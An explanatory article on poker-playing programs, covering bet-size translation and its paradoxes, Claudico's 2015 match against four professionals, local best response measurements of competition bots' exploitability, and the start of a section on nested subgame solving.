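Ganzfried and Sandholm report that the earlier mappings were highly exploitable and that theirs was significantly less exploitable. They also tested it against no-limit programs from the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition and found that it performed "competitively with the prior mappings". They took this to mean that protecting against a worst-case opponent reduced performance only slightly in practice.

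Ganzfried gave a more favourable account in 2015, writing that the mapping outperformed the best earlier approach against competition programs. The original wording is safer to rely on. A small difference is also to be expected, because most competition programs were not trying to exploit translation, so a rule designed to prevent that had few chances to help.

The pseudo-harmonic mapping's exploitability is low only in comparison with weak rules. In 2017, researchers at Carnegie Mellon measured it at 1,465 mbb/h in a reduced version of no-limit hold'em, nearly twice what a player loses by always folding.

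### How a worse bet can make a better program

Ganzfried and Sandholm describe several paradoxes of action abstraction and translation. For example, designers can sometimes improve a program by adding a bet that no good player would make, or by removing one that a good player would make.

A version of the clairvoyance game shows how both can happen. The pot is 1, Player 1 has a stack of 1, and the only legal bets are half the pot and the full pot. In equilibrium, Player 1 uses only the full-pot bet and earns an average of 1/4 of a chip per hand. The program plays as Player 2. If it has trained on only one of the two bet sizes, it treats both bets as that size.

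| Trained bets | Calls half-pot | Calls pot | Opponent's best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pot only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Half-pot only | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Both | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

A program trained only on pot-sized bets calls half-pot bets too rarely. Player 1 can exploit this by betting half the pot with every losing hand and the full pot with every winning hand, which earns 3/8. Adding the half-pot bet to the program's training reduces this to 1/4. Player 1 never bets half the pot in equilibrium, but the program still needs a trained response in case an opponent does.

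If the program has room for only one size, the half-pot bet is the better choice. The program then calls the full-pot bet too often, but the opponent can no longer profit by bluffing, and the average falls from 3/8 to 1/3. So replacing the optimal bet with a suboptimal one improves the program. The program uses its list of bet sizes both to make bets and to respond to the bets it faces, and the best sizes for one purpose may not suit the other.

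The paradox also depends on the translation rule. With the pseudo-harmonic mapping, the program trained only on the pot bet treats a half-pot bet as a check one time in three and as a pot bet otherwise. Overall, it calls two times in three, which is the correct rate, and the opponent's average drops to 1/4. In the full clairvoyance game, a program trained only on a check and an all-in bet can use the mapping to call every possible bet at the right rate. If real poker worked like this, programs wouldn't need to train on the bet sizes in between.

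### Choosing the sizes automatically

Real programs need intermediate bet sizes, and the paradoxes make it risky to choose them by poker judgement alone. Hawkin et al. (2011), in *Automated Action Abstraction of Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games*, had already proposed an algorithm that chooses one or a few bet sizes from the many legal amounts. In no-limit Leduc hold'em, its strategies won significantly more than equilibrium strategies computed with standard sizes chosen by hand. An algorithm from this line of research also helped produce a program that won a division of the 2012 competition.

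*Simultaneous Abstraction and Equilibrium Finding in Games*, by Brown and Sandholm, described a circular problem with automatic selection in 2015. It is hard to know which bets matter without solving the game, but the game is too large to solve until the designers have removed most of the bets. Brown and Sandholm's method selects bets while solving the game. It starts with a small list and adds bets that appear important given the current strategy, without restarting the computation.

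Kroer and Sandholm took a more theoretical approach in *Discretization of Continuous Action Spaces in Extensive-Form Games*. They looked for upper bounds on how much a player can lose when a short list of actions replaces a continuous range, and for the list that minimizes the bound. If the error is at most a fixed multiple of the distance to the nearest listed action, evenly spaced actions give the best guarantee.

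The break-even calling rates show why even spacing in chips is a poor fit for poker. With trained bets of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times the pot, the calling rates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, so half the range of possible rates lies between a check and the first bet. To space the rates evenly, a designer could instead choose bets of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 times the pot, which give rates of 5/6, 2/3, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The calling rate reflects only one aspect of a bet, and a guarantee for a full hand would also have to account for everything that happens after the call.

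Three years later, Kroer and Sandholm, in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, still called abstraction "poorly understood" and noted that earlier results depended on specific assumptions about how designers shrink the game. Li, Fang and Huang (2024), in *RL-CFR*, use reinforcement learning to choose which actions to include in each situation, whereas earlier methods often used a fixed list. Kim and Sandholm (2026) borrow a technique from language processing, treating actions as words and records of play as text, so that the method doesn't rely on knowledge of poker.

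None of these methods can close the gaps between bet sizes in a list computed before play. Memory and solving time limit the list's length, and the effect of adding sizes compounds with each bet in a hand. If each of the four betting rounds allows three bets, a hand can contain up to twelve, and doubling the number of sizes multiplies the number of twelve-bet sequences by 2¹², or 4,096. The actual increase is smaller because players usually run out of chips sooner, but doubling the sizes still only halves the gaps. Ganzfried similarly concludes from his experience with Claudico that even with better sizes or a different translation rule, the program would sometimes have to treat a bet as one of a quite different size.

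### Where the derivation stops applying

The clairvoyance game differs from real poker in several ways, but they are not equally serious. One is that the bettor knows for certain who will win. *Limit Continuous Poker* (2026) describes an older model by John von Neumann that drops this assumption. In the standard version, each player receives a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand. The first player can check or make a bet of fixed size, the second can call or fold, and the higher number wins at a showdown. For a bet of x times the pot, the correct calling rate in this game is

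2(1 + x) / (2(1 + x)² + x).

Against a pot bet, this rate is 4/9, compared with 1/2 in the clairvoyance game. It is lower because a weak hand now sometimes wins after a check. A bluff gives up that chance, so the defender does not need to call as often to discourage bluffing.

The mapping comes surprisingly close to the correct calling rates in von Neumann's game. Suppose a program has the correct rates for half-pot and pot bets, 60% and 44.4%, and uses the mapping for a bet of 75% of the pot. It calls 51.1% of the time, and the correct rate is 50.9%. If it has rates only for a pot bet and an all-in bet, it calls the $63 bet into a $4 pot 5.3% of the time, when it should call 5.8%. Assuming a perfectly informed bettor therefore seems to cause little error, at least when the hand ends after one bet.

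A less obvious problem is that the blueprint may not call the trained sizes at the break-even rates. Ganzfried proves that even in the clairvoyance game, a range of calling rates is safe against a bet smaller than all-in. With stacks as deep as in the Alberta experiments, that range runs from 50% to 99.6% for a pot bet. If a blueprint uses the top of that range, the mapping makes the program call the $63 bet about 12% of the time, nearly twice the highest safe rate. The mapping carries over whatever the blueprint does at A and B, including replies that are safe in the small game only because the opponent has a better option there.

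The formula also covers only calling and folding. A real player can raise, and the derivation does not show that mixing the raising frequencies for A and B gives a good raising frequency for x.

The most damaging assumption is that the hand ends after one bet, because if the hand continues, the program has to play on with the wrong pot size. Schmid gives the example of a 12,000-chip bet when the nearest trained sizes are 10,000 and 15,000, and argues that the program can't properly assess the pot odds there. A randomised rule may get the calling rate right on average, but in any single hand the program still acts on one of two wrong amounts.

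The Alberta example shows how this costs money. After the $63 bet, the pseudo-harmonic mapping makes the program fold far more often than the 2009 rules did. But when it calls, it has treated the bet as pot-sized about 94% of the time, because it hardly ever calls bets it treats as all-in. In those cases, the pot is $12 in the program's model, but the real pot is $130.

Now suppose the opponent bets $349 on the turn, and the program compares this with the real pot. The mapping treats the bet as pot-sized about 40% of the time and as all-in about 60%. If the program also had the right pot in its model, these probabilities would produce the break-even calling rate of 27%. But the pot in its model is too small, so it calls only about 1% of the time when it treats the bet as all-in, and its overall calling rate falls to about 20%. By the simple break-even calculation, the opponent's bluff on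 the turn earns about $32 on average, even though the program has applied the mapping correctly to both bets.

A better formula for translating a single bet cannot fix this, because the error is in the program's record of the earlier bets. Ganzfried saw this off-tree problem affect Claudico and wrote in 2015 that it had received very little study.

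## Claudico against four professionals, 2015

From 24 April to 8 May 2015, the program Claudico played 80,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against four professionals at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh. This was the first no-limit match between a program and top professionals. Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built Claudico with Noam Brown and Sam Ganzfried, organised the match. Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, all specialists in the two-player game, played 20,000 hands each. The blinds were 50 and 100 chips, and both sides started every hand with 20,000 chips.

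The organisers used duplicate scoring, pairing Polk with Les and Kim with Li and putting the members of each pair in different rooms. The chips had no cash value, but the players divided $100,000 according to their results, so each had a reason to look for weaknesses in Claudico.

### A win or a tie

The humans won by 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands (about 92 mbb/h). The chip totals below come from a press release by the university and the casino, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015).

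| Player | Chips won | mbb/h |
|---|---|---|
| Li | 529,033 | 265 |
| Polk | 213,671 | 107 |
| Kim | 70,491 | 35 |
| Les | −80,482 | −40 |

Duplicate scoring removes some of the luck from a pair's combined result, but not from each player's own total. Li and Kim together won about 150 mbb/h, and Polk and Les about 33 mbb/h.

Ganzfried reports that the overall result was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%, and calls it a relatively decisive win for the humans. The press release called it a statistical tie. In the Los Angeles Times' *Great Read* (2015), Polk doubted that the scientists would have said the same if their program had been ahead.

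He had a point, because failing to reach 95% significance does not show that the two sides were equal. If Ganzfried's figures refer to a two-sided test, the standard error was between 47 and 56 mbb/h, and the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to nearly 200. Most likely, the humans were clearly better. Even so, Claudico lost at a lower rate than Nick Frame had against Kim or Ben Sulsky had against Polk.

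### Claudico and Tartanian7

Claudico was an improved version of Tartanian7, the winner of the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. *Hierarchical Abstraction, Distributed Equilibrium Computation, and Post-Processing* (Brown, Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) describes the earlier program. Tartanian7 beat all 13 opponents, by an average of 479 mbb/h overall but only 20 to 33 against the three closest. Its card abstraction kept all 169 types of starting hand separate and grouped hands into 30,000 buckets on each later round. Solving the resulting smaller game took 1,200 hours on 961 processor cores.

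For Claudico, the same supercomputer ran for several months and produced a strategy of about two terabytes. The designers picked the bet sizes by hand, from a tenth of the pot in some situations up to all-in. Claudico used the pseudo-harmonic mapping for bets between these sizes. It also dropped actions the blueprint rarely used, with a stricter cutoff on later rounds, where the computation was less accurate.

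Claudico's bets looked strange to the professionals, who mostly bet between half the pot and the full pot. Claudico sometimes bet a tenth of the pot and sometimes went all in for 20,000 into a pot of 500. When it was first to act, it also limped, or just called the big blind, with nearly 10% of its hands. Poker players traditionally consider this a beginner's mistake. The program's name is Latin for "I limp".

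All of this was at least partly familiar to the players, who had watched Tartanian7 play before the match. Claudico's weaknesses against off-tree bets were clearest in two hands that Ganzfried later reconstructed.

### Folding ace-four

Both hands ended when Claudico folded after putting in a large part of its stack. With stacks of 20,000, a player who has already put in c chips must pay 20,000 − c to call an all-in bet, and the final pot is 40,000. The call is profitable if the player wins more often than

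(20,000 − c) / 40,000.

In the first hand, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit, and the human held a pair of nines. Claudico put in about half its stack before the flop and then folded. This happened because the mapping had treated a raise as a smaller size used in training. Claudico had put in close to 10,000 chips, but its model counted only about 7,000.

With 10,000 chips already in the pot, the formula gives 25%, which matches the figure in Ganzfried's account. With 7,000, it gives 32.5%. The right decision depends on how often Claudico's hand would win against the opponent's *range*, the probabilities of each private hand the opponent could hold at that point. If it would win between 25% and 32.5% of the time, calling was correct, but the blueprint's figures favoured a fold.

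Against the pair of nines, ace-four wins about 33% of the time, so calling would have been worth about 3,200 chips more than folding (0.33 × 40,000 − 10,000), or 32 big blinds. With the pot size in Claudico's model, the same call would have been worth only about 200 chips more.

### Folding king-ten

In its second and more expensive mistake, Claudico folded to an all-in bet on the turn with about three-quarters of its stack already in the pot. It held a king and a ten, which gave it a pair with the highest public card. Its king was a diamond and three of the public cards were diamonds, so one more would complete a flush. The opponent held an ace and a two, with no pair but with the ace of diamonds.

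The error began on the flop, where the human had raised by slightly less than the smallest raise Claudico had trained on. The mapping could treat this as either that raise or a call, and it treated it as a call, which had a probability of only about 3%. For example, if the smallest trained raise was half the pot, a raise of 48% of the pot would have about this chance of being treated as a call.

After that, Claudico's model showed far fewer chips in the pot than were really there. With 15,000 chips already in, a player needs to win only 12.5% of the time to justify a call. If the model had shown 5,000, for example, the required win rate would have been 37.5%.

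Claudico should clearly have called. Unless a straight was possible, the opponent needed a diamond or an ace on the river, which is 11 of the 44 unseen cards. Claudico would therefore have won about 75% of the time, and folding lost it about 25,000 chips on average against that hand. Even if the opponent had already held a small flush, another diamond would usually have given Claudico a higher one. That would have happened about 16% of the time, which was still enough to justify a call.

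After the match, Ganzfried and Polk went through the log files for both hands and agreed that each fold would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size in Claudico's model.

An opponent can repeat the raise, with a 3% chance each time that Claudico misreads it. Over 100 such raises, the chance of at least one misreading is about 95%. The opponent risks little by trying, because Claudico otherwise treats the raise as one of almost the same size. Ganzfried accepts that rare errors like this can add up to a serious weakness against people who know about them.

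### Why a better mapping would not be enough

Ganzfried thought that neither a different mapping nor different bet sizes would have removed the problem, because some wide gaps between trained sizes would always remain.

In an example from Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Endgame Solving in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (2015), the pot is 5,000, each player has 17,500 chips left, and the program was trained on bets of 5,000 and all-in. The opponent bets 10,000. If the program treats this as a bet of 5,000 and calls, its model would have a pot of 15,000 and stacks of 12,500, when the real pot is 25,000 and the stacks are 7,500.

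If the opponent then goes all in on the next round, the program needs to win 19% of the time to justify calling, but it calculates 31% from its model. It should also bluff less than it would in the modeled position, because the real pot is larger and gives the opponent better odds to call.

The pseudo-harmonic mapping would treat the 10,000-chip bet as 5,000 with 40% probability, and as all-in otherwise. If the program treats it as all-in and calls, its model has no chips left to bet, although each player still has 7,500. Another formula would change the probabilities, but the model would still have one of these two wrong pots.

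### Betting to correct the pot

Some programs, including versions of Alberta's, try to size their own bets so that the real pot matches the model's again, as one of Schnizlein's test programs did. In the example above, suppose the blueprint bets 10,000 into the model's pot of 15,000. If the opponent calls, the model's pot will be 35,000. The program can bet 5,000 into the real pot of 25,000 instead, so that a call brings it to the same total and the model is accurate again.

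This method produces a worse bet. The opponent needs to win only 14% of the time to call it, instead of 29% for the bet the blueprint intended. Ganzfried objects to the method because it makes the program take an action it would otherwise avoid. The method also can't help a program that is already facing an all-in bet, as Claudico was in both hands.

### Solving the river with the real pot

Claudico already had a better remedy for the river, the last betting round. There it stopped using the blueprint and computed a new strategy for the rest of the hand. Its designers called this *endgame solving*, and it is an early form of subgame solving. Tartanian7 had played without it because of a last-minute technical problem.

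Ganzfried and Sandholm explain the method with a hand played by an earlier version of the program. It held an eight and a ten, which made no pair with the public cards. The pot was 2,250, and each player had 18,875 chips left.

The program first estimated both players' ranges, meaning the probability that each player held each of the 1,081 possible private hands. To do this, it looked up how likely the blueprint was to have played each hand the same way up to that point, then applied Bayes' rule. It then calculated how often each hand would win against the other player's range and grouped hands of similar strength, which produced 38 groups for one player and 35 for the other.

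Next, it loaded a list of bet sizes prepared for the actual pot and stacks. The options for a first bet were 10%, 33%, 67%, 100%, 150%, 200% and 300% of the pot, and all-in. Finally, it solved this small game exactly using linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The whole process took about seven seconds. The opponent checked, and the new strategy was to check 74% of the time and bluff 26%, usually for two-thirds of the pot or the full pot.

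This method solves one part of the off-tree problem because the calculation starts from the real pot. In the earlier example, the program would start its river calculation with a pot of 25,000, whatever the pot size had been in its model.

In tests against the two strongest programs from the 2013 competition, endgame solving improved results by 87 ± 50 and 29 ± 25 mbb/h on deals where the program reached the river both with and without it. Endgame solving also grouped hands more finely than the blueprint did and solved the small game exactly. The tests did not separate the effects of these two changes from the effect of using the real pot.

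The new calculation used the real pot, but it also inherited some earlier errors because the ranges still depended on how the blueprint had mapped the earlier bets. If the program had treated a large flop bet as a small one, it would misjudge which hands the opponent was likely to hold. In the tests, the program still used the mapping when the opponent made a river bet that was not on the new list. The method also had no general guarantee against a strong opponent, which later work on safe subgame solving aimed to provide.

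Above all, endgame solving started too late to prevent the mistakes with ace-four and king-ten, which happened before the flop and on the turn. Only about a quarter of hands in the tests reached the river. Ganzfried suggested extending real-time computation to the earlier rounds.

### What the professionals did on purpose

The players looked for weaknesses throughout the match. They played from 11 a.m. to 10 p.m., and the Los Angeles Times reported that on many nights they stayed up several more hours to study the day's hands. Claudico did not track how its opponents played, so it would not adapt once they found a weakness.

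In *Jason Les* (Pempus, 2015), an interview in the magazine Card Player, Les said the team used "weird bet sizes all over the place" once they had found ones that the program handled badly. He explained that Claudico worked with only a limited number of sizes and would round anything in between up or down. This is direct evidence that the professionals exploited action translation on purpose.

The two folds are weaker evidence of deliberate exploitation. An opponent could see that Claudico had folded with most of its stack in the pot, but the pot size in its model and the 3% chance that caused the error were visible only in the log files after the match. Neither Les nor Ganzfried claims that the players in those hands chose their raises to cause the mistakes.

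The scores over time do not show how much the players' search helped them. Crowe (2015) reports in *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* that Les was down 228,066 chips after one week. He finished down 80,482, so he won about 148,000 in the rest of the match. But the team led by about 458,000 chips at halfway and added only about 275,000 after that. Claudico also changed during the match, because the supercomputer kept refining its strategy and the designers removed some of its bets.

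Ganzfried had the impression, from an interview with Polk and later conversations, that Polk considered the translation errors Claudico's biggest weakness. Les put more emphasis on its bluffs. He told Pempus that "the big deal" was catching them, and that the players did this by paying attention to which cards Claudico could not be holding.

### Large bluffs and card removal

A third hand that Ganzfried describes shows a weakness unrelated to translation. Claudico bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of about 1,700 with a very weak hand. A bluff this large can be correct, as the clairvoyance game shows, but Claudico chose a poor hand for it, because three of the public cards were spades and it held no spade.

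Ten spades were therefore unaccounted for, and any of the 45 possible pairs would have given the opponent a flush. If Claudico had held one spade, only nine would have remained, making 36 pairs. Poker players call this effect *card removal* and call a card that causes it a *blocker*. It matters most for very large bets, because the opponent should call them with only a few strong hands. A bluff of eleven times the pot breaks even if the opponent calls about 8% of the time.

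Claudico's endgame solver couldn't make full use of this. It grouped hands by how often they would win, so it put a worthless hand with a spade in the same group as a worthless hand without one.

Les used card removal against Claudico. If Claudico bet as though it had the best possible flush and Les held the ace of that suit, he knew it could not have that flush, so he could call with weaker hands than usual.

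Claudico's designers noticed the problem too, and removed the largest bets from the endgame solver partway through the match. Kim later told Ganzfried that, according to the players' own analysis, Claudico had profited from those bets. This doesn't necessarily contradict Les, because the profit included bets with strong hands as well as bluffs. Polk also thought Claudico chose the wrong hands for its large bluffs, but he considered its river play overall the strongest part of the program.

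Ganzfried named the off-tree problem and card removal as the two most important subjects for future work. Nobody measured how many of the 732,713 chips Claudico lost because of either one. The king-ten fold accounts for about 3% of the total, based on the cards the opponent actually held, but Ganzfried singled it out because it was such a bad mistake. A proper estimate for the off-tree problem would need a similar calculation for every hand in which Claudico's model had the wrong pot size.

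## Local best response against the competition bots, 2017

A match score like Claudico's depends on which weaknesses the opponents happen to find. To measure how much a program could lose, researchers need to compute the best response to it. The value of an action depends on everything that could follow it, so the calculation has to cover the whole game and every hand the program might hold. Researchers have done this for limit hold'em, but full no-limit hold'em is far too large. A best response within a program's own small game is easier to compute, but it leaves out every off-tree bet.

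At a workshop in 2017, Lisý and Bowling presented *local best response* (LBR), a method that gives a lower bound on a bot's exploitability rather than the exact value. LBR is a simple poker-playing program with access to the strategy of the bot it plays against. It follows the rules of poker, so on average it can't win more than a true best response would. If LBR wins 3,000 mbb/h from a bot, the bot's exploitability is at least 3,000 mbb/h, apart from sampling error.

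### How LBR chooses an action

At the start of a hand, LBR treats every pair of private cards the bot could hold as equally likely. Each time the bot acts, LBR looks up how often the bot's strategy takes that action with each pair. It multiplies each pair's probability by that frequency, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This gives the bot's exact range, because LBR reads the frequencies from the bot itself and doesn't group any cards.

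LBR then calculates w, its chance of winning if nobody bets again. Before the river, this means dealing out every possible combination of the remaining public cards. If the pot is P and a call costs c, calling is worth

w·P − (1 − w)·c,

where folding is worth 0. For each bet or raise on its menu, LBR looks up how often the bot would fold. If a raise adds b chips to the call, the bot folds with probability f, and LBR beats the hands that stay in with probability w′, the raise is worth

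f·P + (1 − f)·[w′·(P + b) − (1 − w′)·(c + b)].

LBR takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is above 0.

For example, suppose the pot is 100 chips on the river and each player has 900 left. The bot has trained only on pot-sized and all-in bets and uses the hard ratio rule from 2009, so it treats any bet between 10 and 300 chips as a bet of 100. Before the bot acts, its range is 20% strong hands, 40% medium and 40% weak, and LBR's hand beats only the weak ones. The bot then checks, as it does with half its strong hands, all its medium hands and three-quarters of its weak ones. The hands it checks make up 10%, 40% and 30% of its original range, so its new range is 12.5% strong, 50% medium and 37.5% weak. LBR therefore wins 37.5% of the time if it checks.

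The bot folds all its weak hands and 60% of its medium hands to a pot-sized bet. It calls an all-in bet only with strong hands.

| LBR's action | Bot folds | Value in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Check | – | 37.5 |
| Bet 20 | 67.5% | 61 |
| Bet 100 | 67.5% | 35 |
| Bet 900 (all-in) | 87.5% | −25 |

LBR checks if its menu contains only the bot's own bet sizes. If the menu also contains a bet of 20 chips, LBR makes that bet and gains another 23.5 chips, because the bot folds as often as it would to a bet five times as large. LBR finds this mistake by looking up the bot's replies, so it doesn't need a description of the translation rule.

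### The bots and the menus

Lisý and Bowling tested five bots. Two were versions of Alberta's Hyperborean, from 2013 and 2014, and two were from the 2016 competition: Slumbot, by Eric Jackson, which came second, and Act1, by Tim Reiff, which came third. The fifth, which they called Full Cards, used no card abstraction. To make this feasible, it was trained only on pot-sized and all-in bets, with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200. They also asked the developers of the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, who could not support the test before the deadline.

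LBR's smallest action set let it only fold or call. The next added a pot-sized bet and all-in. A third, used against the Hyperboreans, contained exactly the bet sizes those bots were trained with, which the researchers knew. The largest had 56 bets, made up of all-in and 55 sizes from 5% of the pot to about 95 times the pot, each 15% larger than the last.

The researchers also varied the betting rounds in which LBR could choose its actions, and in the other rounds it only checked or called. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/h over 100,000 hands, with 95% margins between ±37 and ±163. For comparison, always folding loses 750 mbb/h. The flop-only results come from a table in Schmid's thesis. In those runs, LBR could still fold or call on the turn and river.

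| LBR's menu | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Full Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Fold, call | Turn, river | 1,006 | 608 | 496 | – | – |
| Plus pot, all-in | Turn, river | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Bot's own sizes | Turn, river | 4,743 | 4,789 | – | – | −536 |
| 56 bets | All | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
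| 56 bets | Flop only | – | 983 | 1,227 | 847 | 1,008 |
| 56 bets | Turn, river | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Each of the four competition bots lost more than 3,000 mbb/h in its worst test, over four times as much as by always folding.

LBR did much worse when it could bet from the start. With 56 bet sizes to choose from in every round, it won 619 mbb/h from the older Hyperborean, about an eighth of what it won when it waited until the turn to bet. LBR looks only one action ahead, so it often makes a large bet early and wins a small pot when it could have waited for more information and won a larger one. Against a player who always calls, LBR won 34 big blinds a hand when it could bet in every round and 49 when it waited until the turn. The best possible result is about 50.

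### Cards or bet sizes

With the smallest menu, LBR never bets, so the bot has no off-tree bets to translate. The older Hyperborean still lost more than it would have by always folding, so these losses must come from card abstraction or a solution that was not fully accurate.

When LBR could make the bets the bots had trained on, their losses rose to several thousand mbb/h, again without any translation. Compared with the Hyperboreans' own bet sizes, the menu of 56 raised LBR's winnings from the 2013 version by 319 mbb/h (roughly ±220) and lowered its winnings from the 2014 version by 114 mbb/h, which is within the noise. This is the main evidence for the view that these bots lost considerably more because of card abstraction than because of missing bet sizes.

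The comparison is less clear for the other two competition bots, because the researchers did not know all the bet sizes those bots had trained on. Act1 lost 705 mbb/h more when local best response could choose from 56 bet sizes than when it could bet only pot or all-in. Act1 may have trained on some of the added sizes, so the increase can't be attributed to translation alone.

The design also can't separate the effects of card abstraction from those of incomplete solving in any of the competition bots. Lisý and Bowling write that recent bots were generally close to an equilibrium of their own small games. That would make card abstraction the main cause of their losses to LBR, but the LBR scores do not test this.

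More fundamentally, each score is only a lower bound, so the difference between two scores is not a bound on anything. Slumbot lost 257 mbb/h less when LBR had more bets to choose from, although a true best response can never do worse with more options. The test probably understates the damage from off-tree bets, because in its most successful runs LBR could not bet before the turn, while both of Claudico's expensive folds began with a misread raise before or on the flop. LBR also can't plan a two-step trick like naïvePA's.

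The effect of off-tree bets is much easier to isolate for Full Cards. Lisý and Bowling could compute the exact best response to it within its own small game, and that response won only 90 mbb/h. The bot did not group any cards, so that loss came from incomplete solving. But LBR with 56 bet sizes won 2,403 mbb/h, so off-tree bets account for at least 2,300 mbb/h of the bot's loss. LBR still won 1,849 mbb/h when its only bets were the minimum, two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in.

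Those results used hard translation. With soft translation, the loss to the 56 bets fell by about 18%, to 1,981 ± 224 mbb/h. Some of this reduction may come from the test itself, because LBR had to estimate the randomised strategy from ten samples.

Whether card abstraction or bet-size abstraction loses more therefore depends on how the designers use memory. The competition bots had more bet sizes and lost mostly because of their card abstraction, while Full Cards played its cards accurately but lost because it had only two bet sizes.

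### Winning matches and being hard to exploit

None of these weaknesses was visible in the competition results. In 2016, every match among the top three bots had a margin below 24 mbb/h. Slumbot beat Act1, but LBR, when its only bet sizes were pot and all-in, won about 1,400 mbb/h more from Slumbot than from Act1.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why the two measures can disagree. A player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against one who chooses at random, but loses every game to one who always chooses paper. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured a similar gap in Leduc hold'em. A program close to equilibrium won 0.72 chips a hand from one that had learned by trial and error. A best response to the same opponent could have won about 2.4 chips a hand, slightly more than a best response could win from a player choosing actions at random.

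A competition champion can also lose to a simpler program. In *OpenHoldem*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) tested a bot that followed rules written by skilled players in their group. It beat Slumbot, which had won the 2018 competition, by 57 mbb/h over 100,000 hands.

LBR needs the probability that the bot would take each action with every hand it could hold, and Jackson and Reiff had to build an interface that supplied this information. The professionals who beat Claudico had no such access and won by a far smaller margin, so LBR's results do not mean that a human could win 3 big blinds a hand from these bots.

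A low LBR score is weaker evidence than a high one. Limited to pot and all-in bets, LBR lost 536 mbb/h to Full Cards, although a best response with the same bets would have won 90 and LBR won 2,403 when allowed more bet sizes. According to *DeepStack* (2017), LBR also lost more than 350 mbb/h to a program that searches during play. It lost about 336 to a program that Li and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own play. Both results are encouraging, but Li and colleagues point out that theirs does not prove that their program is flawless.

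### Learned and deeper best responses

Later researchers tried to replace LBR's assumption that nobody will bet again. Timbers and colleagues trained a neural network to exploit one fixed opponent and combined it with a search that simulates many possible continuations. Like LBR, their method uses the opponent's strategy to work out which hands the opponent is likely to hold.

They compared the two methods on simple hold'em strategies whose exact exploitability they could calculate. Against a player who acts at random, LBR found 65% of the possible winnings and the learned response 99%. Against a player who always calls, LBR found 99% and the learned response 69%. LBR had an advantage there because its assumption about the rest of the hand was exactly right.

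A learned response has to be trained again for each opponent. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, avoid this by searching a few actions ahead with the opponent's strategy held fixed. Beyond that point, they estimate the value of each position as if both players would play an equilibrium from there, so the same estimates work against any opponent. Searching deeper does not always help, because the method can exploit an early mistake and miss a larger one later.

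All three methods have been tried on a newer version of Slumbot, using only fold, call, pot and all-in. The learned response won 1,259 mbb/h, LBR won 1,388 ± 150, and Milec and colleagues' method won 1,774 ± 137. With the same actions, LBR had won 4,020 mbb/h from the 2016 version by waiting for the turn, but waiting did not help against the newer version. Slumbot had apparently improved a great deal, but its largest loss was still more than twice what it would have lost by always folding, even though these opponents probably made no off-tree bets.

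Researchers have since used learned best responses in other games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes tests of Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Best-response agents won about 1 unit per round from an early version of Solly and about 0.25 from later versions. This suggests that Solly became harder to exploit, but the agents might have missed its remaining weaknesses.

### Whether abstraction is obsolete

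Schmid, who helped develop DeepStack, concluded in 2021 that abstraction-based methods were "now mostly obsolete". He called soft translation "a Band-Aid on a bullet wound" and blamed translation for the bots' large losses to LBR.

His explanation fits Full Cards well but not the Hyperboreans, which lost nearly as much to bets they had trained on. Still, his conclusion does not depend on that explanation, because grouping cards is also a form of abstraction.

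Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to Schmid. The best argument against dismissing the older approach completely is that some programs that search during play, including Libratus, still start from a blueprint. The newer Slumbot also lost less, which shows that designers could improve the older approach, though not enough to make it safe.

*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) offers some evidence for Schmid's view. Its neural network trained by self-play for four days, without card abstraction or a fixed list of bet sizes, and plays without search. The network can bet any fraction of the pot, so it encounters many different bets in training and doesn't need translation. Over 900,000 hands against Slumbot, it won 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/h, a statistical tie.

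Its reported LBR value, −1,622.7 ± 158.9, is harder to interpret. The researchers plot LBR results as head-to-head performance, which suggests that the network lost this amount and is therefore highly exploitable. If the number is instead LBR's own result, LBR failed to exploit the network, though a stronger method might still succeed. The tie with Slumbot doesn't show which reading is correct, because Slumbot is itself highly exploitable.

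## Nested subgame solving: computing a reply to the actual bet

Claudico computed a new strategy only on the river, after it had translated the earlier bets. If a program can solve a subgame as soon as an off-tree bet arrives, it doesn't have to translate that bet to another size. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, showed how to do this and measured how much it helps.

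In poker, a *subgame* contains everything that can follow a particular sequence of bets and public cards, for every pair of private cards the players might hold. The best strategy in a subgame depends partly on what the opponent could have earned elsewhere in the game, so a poker program can't ignore how the players got there and search forward, as a chess program can. Brown and Sandholm explain this with a small game called Coin Toss.

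### Coin Toss

A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only Player 1 sees the result. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns $0.50 on average if it is heads and loses $0.50 if it is tails. If Player 1 plays instead, Player 2 guesses the side. Player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. Player 2 can also forfeit, which gives Player 1 $1 and is never a good choice.

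If Player 2 never forfeits and guesses heads with probability h, playing is worth 1 − 2h to Player 1 with heads and 2h − 1 with tails.

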